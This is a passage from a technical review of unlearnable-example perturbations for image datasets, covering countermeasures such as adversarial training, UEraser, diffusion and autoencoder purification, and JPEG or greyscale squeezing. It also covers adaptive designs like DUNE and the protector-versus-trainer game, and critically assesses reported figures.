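Adversarial training can overcome a shortcut if the trainer allows larger changes to the part of the image that contains it. In one test, each image had a handwritten digit in its top half and a CIFAR-10 picture in its bottom half, and both halves predicted the label. Networks learned only the digit. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with the same limit on changes across the whole image, and it failed. Tao and colleagues instead allowed large changes to the digit and none to the picture. Accuracy on test images with randomised digits rose from about 49%, which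 is chance level in this two-class task, to between 88.6% and 91.2%. This method requires the trainer to know where the shortcut is.

REM uses an adversarially trained surrogate so that its perturbations will still work under adversarial training. How well they work depends heavily on the trainer's settings. *Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports only 49.17% accuracy from adversarial training on REM images with a limit of 4/255, half the protector's limit. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.07% with a limit of 8/255, three steps to find each change, and their own learning-rate schedule. Adversarial training on clean images gave 87.16%, so almost none of the protection remained. The larger limit satisfies the condition in the inequality, which may explain the higher accuracy, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

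The price is higher on harder datasets. On clean CIFAR-100, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 74.14% to 59.23%, a loss of almost 15 points.

### Training on the hardest of several augmentations

UEraser, a method by Qin and colleagues, makes large changes to images that leave the object recognisable, rather than changing colour values by a few levels. It combines random fractal brightness distortions, a shuffle of the three colour channels, and TrivialAugment, a standard set of random transformations such as rotations and crops. The trainer makes five random versions of each image, computes the loss on each, and trains on the version with the highest loss.

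Once a network has begun to rely on a shortcut, its loss is low wherever the shortcut survives, so a high loss is a sign that an augmentation has damaged it. If a random augmentation does this 40% of the time, the shortcut survives in 60% of the training images when there is one version of each. With five versions of an image, the shortcut survives in all of them only $0.6^5$, or about 8%, of the time. Otherwise, the trainer can usually identify a version without the shortcut by its high loss.

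After an initial period, UEraser goes back to one random version per image to save time. A cheaper variant, UEraser-Lite, uses one version throughout. These are ResNet-18's accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Standard training | UEraser-Lite | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.78 | 93.94 | 93.66 |
| EM | 21.24 | 90.78 | 93.38 |
| REM | 33.12 | 85.49 | 91.02 |
| HYPO | 72.12 | 85.67 | 87.59 |
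| LSP | 14.95 | 84.92 | 85.07 |
| AR | 12.04 | 92.08 | 93.16 |

Most of the improvement comes from the augmentations rather than from choosing the worst one. For EM, brightness distortions and TrivialAugment gave 48.05% without the channel shuffle and 90.78% with it. This makes sense if the network recognises EM perturbations mainly by the differences between colour channels.

A third variant chooses the worst version throughout 300 passes over the data. It reached 95.24% accuracy when training on EM images and 94.95% on LSP images, slightly more than standard training on clean images. The longer training and stronger augmentation might well raise accuracy for clean images too, so these results don't show that protection improved the data. A fair comparison would apply the same procedure to clean images.

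Qin and colleagues also tested a protector who knows the method and computes EM perturbations on augmented images. When the protector prepared for the brightness distortions and the channel shuffle, UEraser's accuracy fell from 93.38% to 89.07%, its worst result in the test. Preparing for all three kinds of augmentation lowered it only to 90.79% and weakened the protection against ordinary training, where accuracy rose from 21.21% to 44.26%. A protector with a budget of 8/255 apparently struggles to find a pattern that survives so many different transformations. But the test covers only EM, and a pattern designed from the start to survive cropping and colour changes might do better.

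UEraser also worked on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was between 68.42% and 71.14% on EM, LSP and AR images, compared with 74.83% for clean training. The ImageNet results are less informative because the researchers shrank the photographs to 32×32 pixels. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that on photographs of 224×224 pixels, UEraser gave 71.38% accuracy on TAP images, but only 20.92% on REM and 3.82% on EM.

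### Rebuilding images with a diffusion model

Purification changes the images once, before training, and the trainer can then use any network and training routine. *The Devil's Advocate* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2023) presents AVATAR, a method that purifies images with a diffusion model, which is a generative network that turns random noise into a realistic image in many small steps.

AVATAR first adds noise to a protected image $\tilde x$:

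$$\bar x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha}\;\tilde x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha$ gets smaller the more noise the trainer adds. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, which is essential because the noise damages the image content as well as the perturbation. With $\alpha=0.9$ and colour values between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, while a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to about 0.06. The noise is therefore much larger than the perturbation at any single pixel, but the outline of the ship remains visible. The model was trained on images without perturbations, so it replaces the lost detail with detail that is likely to appear in ordinary photographs.

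Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude from a theorem that imperceptible perturbations cannot protect data. The theorem limits the squared error between the purified image and the original to $2(\mu+1)\Delta$, provided that

$$2\ln\frac{2\lVert\delta\rVert^2+4d}{\mu\Delta}\;\le\;t^*\beta_{t^*}\;\le\;\frac{\mu\Delta}{4d}$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values, $t^*\beta_{t^*}$ measures the amount of noise, and $\mu$ and $\Delta$ are positive quantities from the derivation. A larger perturbation $\delta$ raises the lower limit, so the trainer needs more noise, and too much noise destroys the picture.

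The theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it allows the purified image to be as far from the original as any image could be. For a CIFAR-10 image, $4d$ is 12,288, while $2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is about 24 at the usual budget, so the perturbation hardly affects the condition. Both limits can hold together only if $\mu\Delta$ is at least about $2.8d$. The limit on the squared error is then more than $5.6d$, but the squared error between two images with values between −1 and 1 is at most $4d$.

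Yu and colleagues tested AVATAR on CIFAR-10 and got accuracy between 86.06% and 89.64% for EM, REM, TAP, SEP and AR. Accuracy was lower for LSP (81.15%), NTGA (80.72%) and OPS (71.62%). OPS changes a single pixel by much more than the noise AVATAR adds, and that noise averages out over the many pixels in an LSP patch, so parts of both perturbations may survive. Purifying unprotected images lowered accuracy from 94.57% to 89.61%.

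The diffusion model in that test had learned from the clean CIFAR-10 images themselves. A trainer with such a model would already have the originals and not need the protected copies. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider a more realistic case, in which a company uses its generative model of faces in general to clean up photos of particular people. They report that a model trained on a similar kind of image also works. The CIFAR-10 result is better read as an upper limit on what the trainer could achieve with unrelated data.

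### An autoencoder that needs no clean images

Yu and colleagues purify images with a variational autoencoder trained only on the protected images. Its encoder compresses each image into a short list of noisy numbers called latents, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. The trainer can limit how much information the latents carry. Under a tight limit, the decoder still reproduces the object in the image, such as a ship, but loses much of the perturbation. At the same overall image quality, a classifier trained on the autoencoder's images was more accurate than one trained on JPEG-compressed images.

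Their explanation starts with a feature that takes a different average value in each of two classes. Let $r$ be half the distance between the averages, divided by the spread within a class. A strong shortcut has a large $r$. The information limit penalises latents for departing from a standard bell curve, and the penalty $K$ for this feature satisfies

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\;\le\;K\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)$$

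For $r=1$ the penalty is at most 0.35, and for $r=10$ it is at least 1.61. An encoder that can transmit little information therefore has to blur the strong cue more. The analysis treats the features as independent and leaves out how the decoder learns. A simpler reason probably also contributes. The autoencoder minimises the squared difference between input and output, and leaving out a faint perturbation increases that difference only slightly.

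A tight limit also blurs the picture. Their full method, D-VAE, gets around this with a second decoder that estimates the perturbation. For an image $x$, its reconstruction $\hat x$ and the estimated perturbation $\hat p$, the trainer minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert (x-\hat x)-\hat p\rVert^2+\lambda\,\max(K_z,\,k)$$

$K_z$ is the information penalty for all the latents, $k$ is the level below which the penalty no longer matters, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The second term trains the new decoder to predict what the first decoder left out. The new decoder receives the latents and a learned vector for the image's class, so it can easily reproduce whatever the leftovers of a class have in common, which is mostly the perturbation.

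The trainer runs this twice. In the first round, the trainer sets a tight limit and subtracts $\hat p$ from each image. In the second, the trainer loosens the limit and subtracts the new estimate. The trainer then passes the result through the autoencoder once more and trains on the output.

The two rounds are needed for different perturbations. Without the first round, accuracy was 66.76% on LSP and 51.71% on OPS, compared with 91.20% and 88.95% for the full method. Without the second, accuracy was still 93.47% on LSP, but only 21.12% on TAP and 11.49% on AR. Subtraction works well on patterns shared within a class, and reconstruction is needed for the rest.

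Yu and colleagues checked whether $\hat p$ contains the shortcut by adding it to clean images and training a network on the result. The estimates had the same effect as the original perturbations. The network classified 9.6% of clean test images correctly with the EM estimates and 12.9% with the AR ones, but 91.3% and 100% of the original protected images.

The same property helps with partly protected datasets, where low-quality JPEG does more harm than good. The trainer adds each image's estimate to that image, trains a network on the results, and tests it on the dataset as published. The network classifies protected images correctly and mostly fails on clean ones, so the trainer can tell which images to purify. This method found at least 99.9% of the EM and LSP images. When only 20% of the dataset was protected, it also flagged many clean images, including more than one for every protected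 image with LSP. These errors do little harm, since purifying clean images lowers accuracy by only about a point. A classifier trained on the resulting mixture reached 93.50% accuracy with EM and 93.20% with LSP, compared with about 85% with JPEG.

On the 100-class ImageNet subset, D-VAE reached between 72.56% and 76.56% accuracy, about four points less than clean training on average. Its margin over other methods there is less certain. For REM and LSP, the paper's ImageNet figures for adversarial training and squeezing match its CIFAR-100 figures to the second decimal, so they were probably copied into the wrong table.

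### What each method needs and misses

Yu and colleagues also compared the methods directly, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with eight perturbations (EM, REM, TAP, NTGA, SEP, LSP, AR and OPS). Their version of orthogonal projection includes strong augmentation.

| Method | Needs clean images? | Accuracy, unprotected images | Mean accuracy, eight perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 94.57 | 15.69 |
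| JPEG | No | 85.47 | 82.64 |
| Orthogonal projection | No | 86.78 | 63.19 |
| Adversarial training | No | 85.17 | 74.68 |
| UEraser | No | 92.27 | 65.06 |
| AVATAR | Yes, for the diffusion model | 89.61 | 84.67 |
| D-VAE | No | 93.29 | 90.01 |

JPEG compression does better on average than three of the learned methods, although it takes almost no computation. Adversarial training has a lower average than JPEG only because it reached 9.48% on OPS. It averages about 84% on the other seven perturbations.

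Yu and colleagues measured 67.11% on EM and 49.14% on AR for UEraser, whereas Qin and colleagues reported more than 93% on both in the original paper. Training time may explain much of the gap. Yu and colleagues describe 60 passes as their standard for CIFAR-10, but Qin and colleagues used 200 and warn that even the Lite version needs more than 150 to converge. The comparison is fair for a trainer with a fixed amount of computing time, but it understates what UEraser can do.

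The methods also differ in how much computation they add and how often they repeat it. Orthogonal projection adds only a linear fit. Adversarial training repeats its search for the worst change at every step and for every new network. UEraser with five versions of each image needs about as much computation per step as a five-step search, but a trainer can process the versions in parallel. AVATAR and D-VAE process each dataset once, which saves computation if the trainer wants to try several networks.

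D-VAE has the best results here, but its developers ran the comparison, and all eight perturbations they tested are older than D-VAE, so none was designed to get past it. The method also depends on assumptions about how the protector changed the images. Yu and colleagues set the information limits so that the reconstruction error is about as large as a typical perturbation, and the subtraction step suits a pattern added to an image, but not necessarily one made by blurring it. Later purifiers such as BridgePure, from 2025, learn from pairs of original and protected images. A trainer with access to the protection service can make these pairs by submitting a small set of unprotected images.

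## Can a protector design perturbations that survive the transformations?

Most of the perturbations that greyscale and JPEG compression undo predate Image Shortcut Squeezing (ISS), so their designers had no reason to prepare for it. An adaptive protector knows which transformation the trainer will apply and looks for a perturbation that still predicts the label afterwards. Within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, protectors have found perturbations that survive greyscale, but they have succeeded only slightly against strong JPEG compression. They have come much closer to withstanding it by making larger changes to the images.

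### How attackers got past squeezing at test time

Such tests are worth running because squeezing also looked effective against adversarial examples as long as attackers didn't take it into account.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past Xu and colleagues' detector, which compares the predictions for an image and its squeezed copy. They did this by making adversarial examples from existing methods stronger. One of these methods has a setting for how much the wrong class must outscore all the others. As they raised it, the share of 100 CIFAR-10 images that fooled both the network and the detector rose from 32% to 100%. If the network is confident enough in the wrong class, it probably also predicts that class for the squeezed copy, so the predictions agree and the detector doesn't flag the image.

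The stronger examples needed larger changes. With this method, the largest change to a colour value, averaged over the successful images, grew from about 8 levels to 62. A simpler method succeeded on every image with a limit of about 18 levels, whereas the detector's original tests had used a limit of 2.

An attacker who knows the transformation can also optimise through it, but rounding makes this difficult for JPEG. To improve a perturbation, the attacker has to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss after compression. JPEG rounds coefficients of 0.40 and 0.41 steps to zero, so the calculated effect is zero and doesn't indicate how to change the pixel.

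A differentiable stand-in solves this by replacing the rounding with a smooth function. One example is

$$r(s)=\operatorname{round}(s)+\big(s-\operatorname{round}(s)\big)^3$$

where $s$ is the coefficient divided by its step. At $s=0.4$ the function has the value 0.064 and a slope of 0.48, so the optimisation can detect that a slightly larger coefficient would be closer to surviving. Alternatively, the attacker can use real JPEG compression to calculate the loss, and then calculate the gradient as if JPEG had left the image unchanged.

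Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found in *Keep It Real* that JPEG gives little protection against such attacks. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 5.19% of JPEG-compressed ImageNet photographs when perturbations were limited to 4/255, and 0.24% when the limit was 8/255. Some learned compressors, which fill in realistic detail where they have discarded the original, gave more protection. With two of them, accuracy was about 21% at 8/255, compared with 8.60% and 12.20% when the same compressors produced less realistic detail.

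If the transformation is random, the attacker averages over it. For a protector who lowers the loss, as in error-minimising perturbations (EM), this gives

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $t$ is a transformation drawn at random and $f$ is the surrogate. The resulting perturbation $\delta$ has to work for most of the transformations in the collection, but nothing prepares it for others. REM perturbations already come from this kind of averaging, and both greyscale and JPEG undo them on CIFAR-10.

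These tools are harder to apply to unlearnable datasets. An attacker at test time has a trained network and can search for a weakness in it separately for each image, while a protector has to influence a network that has not been trained yet. After compression, the perturbation must still indicate the class across thousands of images and be easier to learn than the objects in them.

### Perturbations without colour

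Greyscale is the easier of the two transformations to prepare for, because it leaves a perturbation unchanged if the protector adds the same amount to red, green and blue. In *Going Grayscale*, Liu and colleagues imposed this restriction on EM and gave the surrogate only grey versions of the images. A trainer who converted the images to greyscale then reached 44.67% accuracy, compared with 90.06% for ordinary EM. But the restricted perturbations were also weaker against a trainer who didn't transform the images, whose accuracy rose from 24.47% to 43.34%.

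The researchers corrected most of this with one further change. While computing the perturbation, they randomly cropped and mirrored the picture underneath it but kept the perturbation in place. Accuracy then fell to 24.98% with greyscale and 25.98% without it, averaged over five runs. A perturbation that has to work on top of a shifting picture cannot depend on where the ship's outline is, which may be why it became a more reliable cue. Cropping and mirroring without the colour restriction did not help, since greyscale still restored accuracy to 91.47%.

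The choice of surrogate made a surprisingly large difference. A ResNet-18 trained with greyscale reached 11.14% accuracy when the colour-free perturbations were computed on VGG-11, an older convolutional network, and 28.97% when they were computed on a ResNet-18.

A test with mixed data shows what the protector gives up by preparing for greyscale. Liu and colleagues started with 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images and added 15,000 others:

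| Images added | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89 | 61.99 |
| EM | 67.14 | 87.41 |
| Colour-free EM | 78.78 | 72.11 |
| Unaltered | 89.26 | 87.95 |

Ordinary EM images add little for a trainer who keeps the colours, but they are nearly as good as clean images once converted to greyscale. The colour-free version reduces the gain from greyscale, but its images raise accuracy by about 15 points under ordinary training, compared with three for ordinary EM. The protector therefore has to guess whether a trainer is likely to use greyscale.

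Adversarial training still works as well as before, giving 84.38% accuracy on the colour-free images compared with 85.30% on clean ones. The perturbations stay within 8/255, so they are no harder to cancel with small changes than ordinary EM perturbations.

### Preparing for JPEG as well

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested their own method against protectors who adapt to it. They added differentiable greyscale, JPEG or both to the EM computation, so that the surrogate learned from transformed images. The last column below gives the best accuracy a trainer could get by choosing among the four options. All figures are test accuracies, in percent, on clean CIFAR-10 images.

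| Training images | Budget | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG | Both | Trainer's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 94.68 | 92.41 | 85.38 | 83.79 | 94.68 |
| EM | 8/255 | 21.05 | 93.01 | 81.50 | 83.06 | 93.01 |
| EM for greyscale | 8/255 | 17.81 | 16.60 | 76.71 | 74.16 | 76.71 |
| EM for JPEG | 8/255 | 17.11 | 89.18 | 83.11 | 82.85 | 89.18 |
| EM for both | 8/255 | 48.93 | 46.29 | 69.48 | 66.26 | 69.48 |
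| EM | 16/255 | 19.32 | 80.60 | 84.32 | 82.12 | 84.32 |
| EM for greyscale | 16/255 | 10.01 | 12.14 | 50.14 | 52.07 | 52.07 |
| EM for JPEG | 16/255 | 21.63 | 64.83 | 68.21 | 81.22 | 81.22 |
| EM for both | 16/255 | 19.71 | 22.68 | 28.94 | 30.51 | 30.51 |

At 8/255, perturbations designed to survive greyscale still work when the trainer applies it, as in the earlier paper. Designing them to survive JPEG fails, since a trainer who applies JPEG still reaches 83.11% accuracy. That is slightly higher than with EM perturbations not designed for JPEG, and close to the 85.38% for unaltered images.

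Liu and colleagues suggest that the protector might need to prepare for several JPEG qualities at once. They also tried the method that runs real JPEG compression and approximates only its gradient, but accuracy was still 83.70%, so the mismatch between the stand-in and real JPEG cannot be the whole problem. The small budget is a likelier cause, because most patterns limited to 8 levels are too weak to survive JPEG's rounding at quality 10.

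Oddly, perturbations designed to survive greyscale resist JPEG better than those designed to survive JPEG, with a lower accuracy of 76.71%. This could be because JPEG degrades colour more than brightness, and the greyscale perturbations change only brightness.

When the protector prepares for both transformations, a trainer who applies both reaches 66.26% accuracy, about 17 points below what the same transformations give on unaltered images. However, a trainer who applies neither reaches 48.93%, up from 21.05% without that preparation. Qin and colleagues saw the same trade-off when a protector prepared for all the augmentations in UEraser. A fixed perturbation budget apparently does not leave enough room for a pattern that is both robust to many transformations and very easy to learn.

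The paper ranks the perturbations by average accuracy over the four options. By that measure, preparing for greyscale alone is best for the protector at 8/255, with 46.32% compared with 57.74% for preparing for both. But a trainer who can measure accuracy on a few clean images will pick the option with the highest accuracy. Against that trainer, preparing for both is better, limiting accuracy to 69.48% compared with 76.71% for greyscale alone.

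Liu and colleagues adapted the linearly separable patches (LSP) by enlarging them from 8×8 to 16×16 pixels, so that JPEG would remove less, and by giving all three colour channels the same values. The adapted patches no longer protected the data, since a network trained on it without any countermeasure reached 93.01%. A 32×32 image has room for only four patches of this size. With the L2 budget of 1 used for LSP elsewhere in the paper, each patch would brighten or darken a quarter of the image by about 5 levels. Ordinary photographs differ in brightness by far more than that, so the patches are probably too weak a cue for the network to learn.

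### What a larger budget changes

The results at 16/255, which are in an appendix, are very different. When the perturbations are designed for both transformations, the trainer gets 22.68% accuracy with greyscale, 28.94% with JPEG and 30.51% with both. The perturbations also remain effective against ordinary training, which gets 19.71%.

Liu and colleagues conclude in the abstract that adaptive perturbations fall short of an ideal protection against ISS. This fairly describes the tests at 8/255, but they also write in the main text that the results at 16/255 follow the same pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the table. JPEG recovers most of the accuracy at 8/255, while neither transformation brings accuracy above a third at 16/255. Liu and colleagues also expect that better designs will be able to bypass ISS, and their appendix already contains something close to an example.

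JPEG's rounding makes the change plausible, because its steps stay the same size when the perturbation doubles. Rounding sometimes removes a uniform brightness shift of 8 levels entirely. A shift of 16 levels changes a block's average coefficient by 128, which is more than its step of 80, so at least one full step always remains and the block ends up 10 or 20 levels brighter.

The paper gives two conflicting accuracies for ordinary EM with JPEG at 16/255, 84.32% and 63.44%, so it is less certain how much of the success comes from preparing for the transformations and how much from the larger budget. Preparing for both transformations lowers accuracy by 55 points from the first figure or 34 from the second. Either drop is large, but the doubt about which perturbations the researchers used could also apply to the adapted ones.

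Whether 16/255 is acceptable depends on the use. It is four times the budget that Fowl and colleagues called almost imperceptible, and broad brightness patterns of this strength are likely to show in a clear sky or on a plain wall. A professional photographer might refuse them, while someone who posts casual snapshots might not mind. *Going Grayscale* used the same budget for ImageNet, following Huang and colleagues, so it is not unusual in this literature.

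If the protector uses a larger budget, a trainer who matches it also loses more accuracy to adversarial training itself. The usual guarantee for adversarial training requires the trainer's changes to be at least as large as the protector's. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 images gave 80.59% accuracy with a limit of 8/255, but only 60.15% with 16/255.

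### Later designs within the usual budget

PIL, the method from *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, survives greyscale without special preparation, but not strong JPEG compression. Adversarial training restored even more accuracy than JPEG did, reaching 83.36% at a limit of 4/255, three points below the result for clean images. The paper argues that forcing the trainer into such computationally heavy training is a practical victory for a protector who spent less than a minute. This argument is less convincing because JPEG compression, which takes almost no computation, already recovers most of the accuracy. The paper tested only standard countermeasures, so a trainer who designs one for PIL might recover more.

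Semantic Deep Hiding, a 2024 method that hides other image content inside each picture, has the same weakness. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on the protected images reached only 10.28% accuracy without a countermeasure and 14.03% with greyscale. Accuracy rose to 81.19% with JPEG compression and to 87.22% with ECLIPSE, which purifies images with a diffusion model. None of these countermeasures was specific to Semantic Deep Hiding.

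Another approach is to spread the cue over fine and broad patterns, so that no transformation removes all of it. Liu and colleagues tried the simplest version in the ISS paper, averaging each image's smooth EM perturbation with its fine-grained TAP perturbation. The mixture withstood greyscale (18.93%) but not JPEG (84.62%). Averaging halves the strength of both, and the EM part relies largely on colour differences, which JPEG weakens.

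Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, instead train a network to generate perturbations that work across the whole range of spatial frequencies. At each training step, they remove a randomly chosen band of frequencies from the perturbed image and require the surrogate to classify what remains:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\Big(f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(M\odot\mathcal{F}(x+\delta))\big),\,y\Big)-H(\delta)$$

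Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies, and $M$ is a mask that sets one band to zero. This again averages over a random transformation, here the removal of a frequency band. The second term rewards perturbations whose energy is spread over many frequencies. If $P$ is the share of the energy at each frequency, then $H=-\sum P\log P$. For a 32×32 pattern, $H$ is 0 if every pixel's brightness changes by the same amount, and reaches its maximum of $\ln 1024\approx 6.9$ if all frequencies are equally strong.

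Two more terms link the broad and fine parts of the perturbed image. One pushes the surrogate to make the same prediction for the broad part as for the fine part, because Cai and colleagues consider the fine part the stronger cue. The other limits how differently the perturbation distorts the two parts. The perturbation budget remains 8/255.

Cai and colleagues compare FUSE with earlier methods after low-pass filtering, which removes fine, high-frequency detail and keeps broad patterns. They report that LSP, TUE and GUE lose most of their effect, while networks trained on FUSE images still have accuracy close to chance. They conclude that existing perturbations depend mainly on high frequencies.

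This conclusion fits poorly with the ISS experiments. In those experiments, LSP consisted of smooth patches. Median filtering also removes fine detail, but it raised accuracy on LSP images to only 29.85%. The networks may rely on the sharp edges between the patches, which a low-pass filter blurs but a median filter tends to preserve. If so, a perturbation that looks smooth can still depend on its high frequencies to work.

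A perturbation that survives a low-pass filter also may not survive JPEG compression. The filter leaves broad patterns at full strength, however faint they are. JPEG rounds broad patterns as well as fine ones, and with perturbations limited to 8/255, many of the broad patterns are smaller than a rounding step.

### Blurring each class differently

CUDA avoids the problem of faint patterns by blurring the images in each class with that class's own filter instead of adding a pattern. The network can then recognise a ship by how its edges are blurred.

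A row of four pixels at an edge is enough to show how large the changes can be. Suppose the brightness values are 100, 100, 200 and 200, and the filter replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Blurred | 100 | 125 | 175 | 200 |
| Blurred, changes limited to 8 | 100 | 108 | 192 | 200 |

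(The outer neighbours have the same values as pixels 1 and 4.) The filter changes nothing in a plain area but shifts the pixels at the edge by 25 levels, about three times the usual budget of 8. Limiting the changes to 8 leaves the edge almost as sharp as before, which explains why the version of CUDA with a budget of 8/255 hardly protects CIFAR-10. Blurring without this limit lowers image quality, but it is easier to overlook than a tint or a patch pattern of the same numerical size because people are used to slightly soft photographs.

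Greyscale cannot remove the class-specific blur if the protector uses the same filter for all three colour channels, because blurring an image and then turning it grey gives the same result as turning it grey and then blurring it. Wang and colleagues measured 22.89% accuracy with greyscale, compared with 25.48% without a countermeasure. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 49.32%, somewhat more than JPEG did, while orthogonal projection raised it only to 28.66%.

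Trainers have developed countermeasures to CUDA too. COIN, presented at AAAI 2025, applies a random matrix transformation to each image. When the distortion varies from image to image, CUDA's blur no longer reliably indicates the class. In tests by Wang and colleagues, COIN raised accuracy on CUDA images to 72.02% with ResNet-18 and 73.48% with VGG-19.

COIN is specialised, however. It left accuracy at 19.49% on EM images and 24.68% on LSP images, although JPEG compression undoes both perturbations. A trainer therefore has to suspect a convolution-based perturbation before choosing COIN. COIN is part of a project that also covers detecting such perturbations.

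### A colour shift on top of a fine pattern

DUNE, which Wang and colleagues introduce in the same 2026 paper, has the strongest published results against greyscale and JPEG together. It combines two perturbations that fail under different transformations.

The first is a fine-grained pattern within the usual 8/255. As in TAP, the protector pushes each image towards a wrong class, here the one three places further along the list of classes. The second is a uniform colour shift that is the same for every image in a class. Every ship, for example, gets one fixed amount added to red, another to green and another to blue. The protector looks for shifts that also move the surrogate's prediction towards the wrong class, using a gradient-free search that starts with ten candidates and repeatedly moves them towards the best found so far. For both perturbations, the protector averages over five copies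 of a ResNet-18 saved at different stages of training, so that neither depends too closely on a single network.

Wang and colleagues tested each part separately, using the five saved copies in every test. The figures are ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Perturbation | No countermeasure | Greyscale | JPEG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine pattern only | 12.77 | 9.82 | 80.65 | 77.50 |
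| Colour shift only | 20.70 | 64.44 | 31.93 | 28.96 |
| Both | 12.54 | 11.85 | 31.18 | 24.41 |

The fine pattern resists greyscale, and the colour shift resists JPEG and adversarial training. In the paper's main comparison, accuracy on DUNE images, averaged over three runs, was 10.18% with greyscale, 28.88% with JPEG and 57.49% with ECLIPSE, the most effective of the seven standard countermeasures.

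The part of DUNE's perturbation that stays within 8/255 is as vulnerable to JPEG as older perturbations are. DUNE resists JPEG only because of its colour shift, which is not subject to this budget. Instead, DUNE penalises the shift when the image becomes too different from the original by three measures of similarity. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is $20\log_{10}(255/e)$, where $e$ is the typical size of the change. The penalty starts when this ratio falls below 20, which corresponds to a change of 25.5 levels, about three times the usual budget of 8. The other two measures may keep the actual shifts smaller.

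A brightness shift of 25 levels would easily survive JPEG, since it changes a block's average coefficient by 200 and JPEG rounds that coefficient in steps of 80. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the robustness to using two separate domains, colour and space. As evidence, they replaced the colour shift with broad class-wise region patterns, kept the fine pattern, and found that JPEG restored accuracy to about 81%. But they do not give the strength of the region patterns, and if it was within 8/255, that low strength could explain the result equally well.

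The colour shift may be less visible than one would expect from its numerical size. A viewer who has never seen the original might attribute a slight tint over the whole picture to the camera's white balance. The tint would be easier to notice in an album, where all pictures of the same kind would share it.

### When the trainer adapts to the colour shift

Wang and colleagues also tested trainers who know how DUNE works. In one test, the trainer added random colour shifts and random noise to every image to mask both cues. Accuracy stayed below 30% on all four architectures. Replacing the noise with adversarial training improved accuracy only somewhat.

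Removing the colour shift works much better than drowning it out. A trainer can subtract each image's average red value from all its red values, and do the same for green and blue. If the protector has added $\Delta$ to the channel $x$, then

$$(x+\Delta)-\operatorname{mean}(x+\Delta)=x-\operatorname{mean}(x)$$

so the shift cancels exactly, without the trainer knowing its size or the class it belongs to. JPEG can then deal with the fine pattern. Wang and colleagues tested JPEG together with a normalisation of each image's colour channels, and accuracy rose to 67.97% for ResNet-18 and 65.77% for VGG-19. Another colour correction combined with JPEG gave about 56% for both networks.

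The paper presents these results as further evidence of DUNE's robustness, because the same treatment gave about 80% on six older perturbations. However, one additional line of preprocessing still raises the trainer's accuracy from 28.88% to 67.97%, which is a large gain. Some of the cue evidently remains, probably because colour values cannot exceed 255. Where the shift pushes bright pixels past this limit, the protected image loses detail that subtracting the average does not restore.

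On larger photographs, the trainer may not need to adapt. On 100 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-18 trained on DUNE images reached 7.93% accuracy with JPEG and 14.67% with greyscale, but 49.22% with UEraser. UEraser gave similar results on EM, REM and LSP images in the same test, between 49.80% and 53.40%.

The colour shift is also the same for every image in a class, so one leaked original from that class is enough to work it out, as Yu and colleagues pointed out for class-wise perturbations. The fine pattern hardly affects this estimate, because it largely averages out over the image's pixels.

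## Who has the advantage when both sides adapt?

DUNE withstood JPEG compression until a trainer who knew the method also normalised the colours. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that being able to respond in this way gives the trainer the decisive advantage, at least for photos of faces.

### Why the order of moves matters

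They argue that nobody can change a photo once a company has scraped it, while the company can choose its training method later, including any method invented since the upload.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game in rounds. In each round, the protector uploads new photos with its best current perturbation, and the trainer may use everything it has collected so far. If the trainer finds a method in round 5 that defeats the perturbations of rounds 1 to 4, the protector can switch to a better perturbation in round 6, but the trainer can ignore the new photos and keep using the old ones. A better perturbation doesn't protect photos that are already uploaded, so the two sides don't end up in an arms race.

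This argument only holds if old photos stay useful. Faces change slowly enough that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise the same person at 30. The argument is weaker for images that lose their value within months, because temporary protection might be enough.

The trainer also knows more than the users. A protection tool for ordinary users has to be public, so a company can run it on any photos and study the results. The users never see the company's model and can't tell whether the protection worked. People do have the advantage when they disguise their faces in front of a finished recognition system, because the company has committed first and they can adapt to its system.

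The trainer needs to succeed only once, while the protector has to hold out against every future attempt. OPS, for example, resisted adversarial training in 2022, but JPEG compression undid it a year later. The trainer isn't guaranteed to find a method that works, but there is good reason to expect it, because people must still be able to recognise the picture. The content is therefore still there, and the trainer only needs a network that uses it.

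### Fawkes and LowKey

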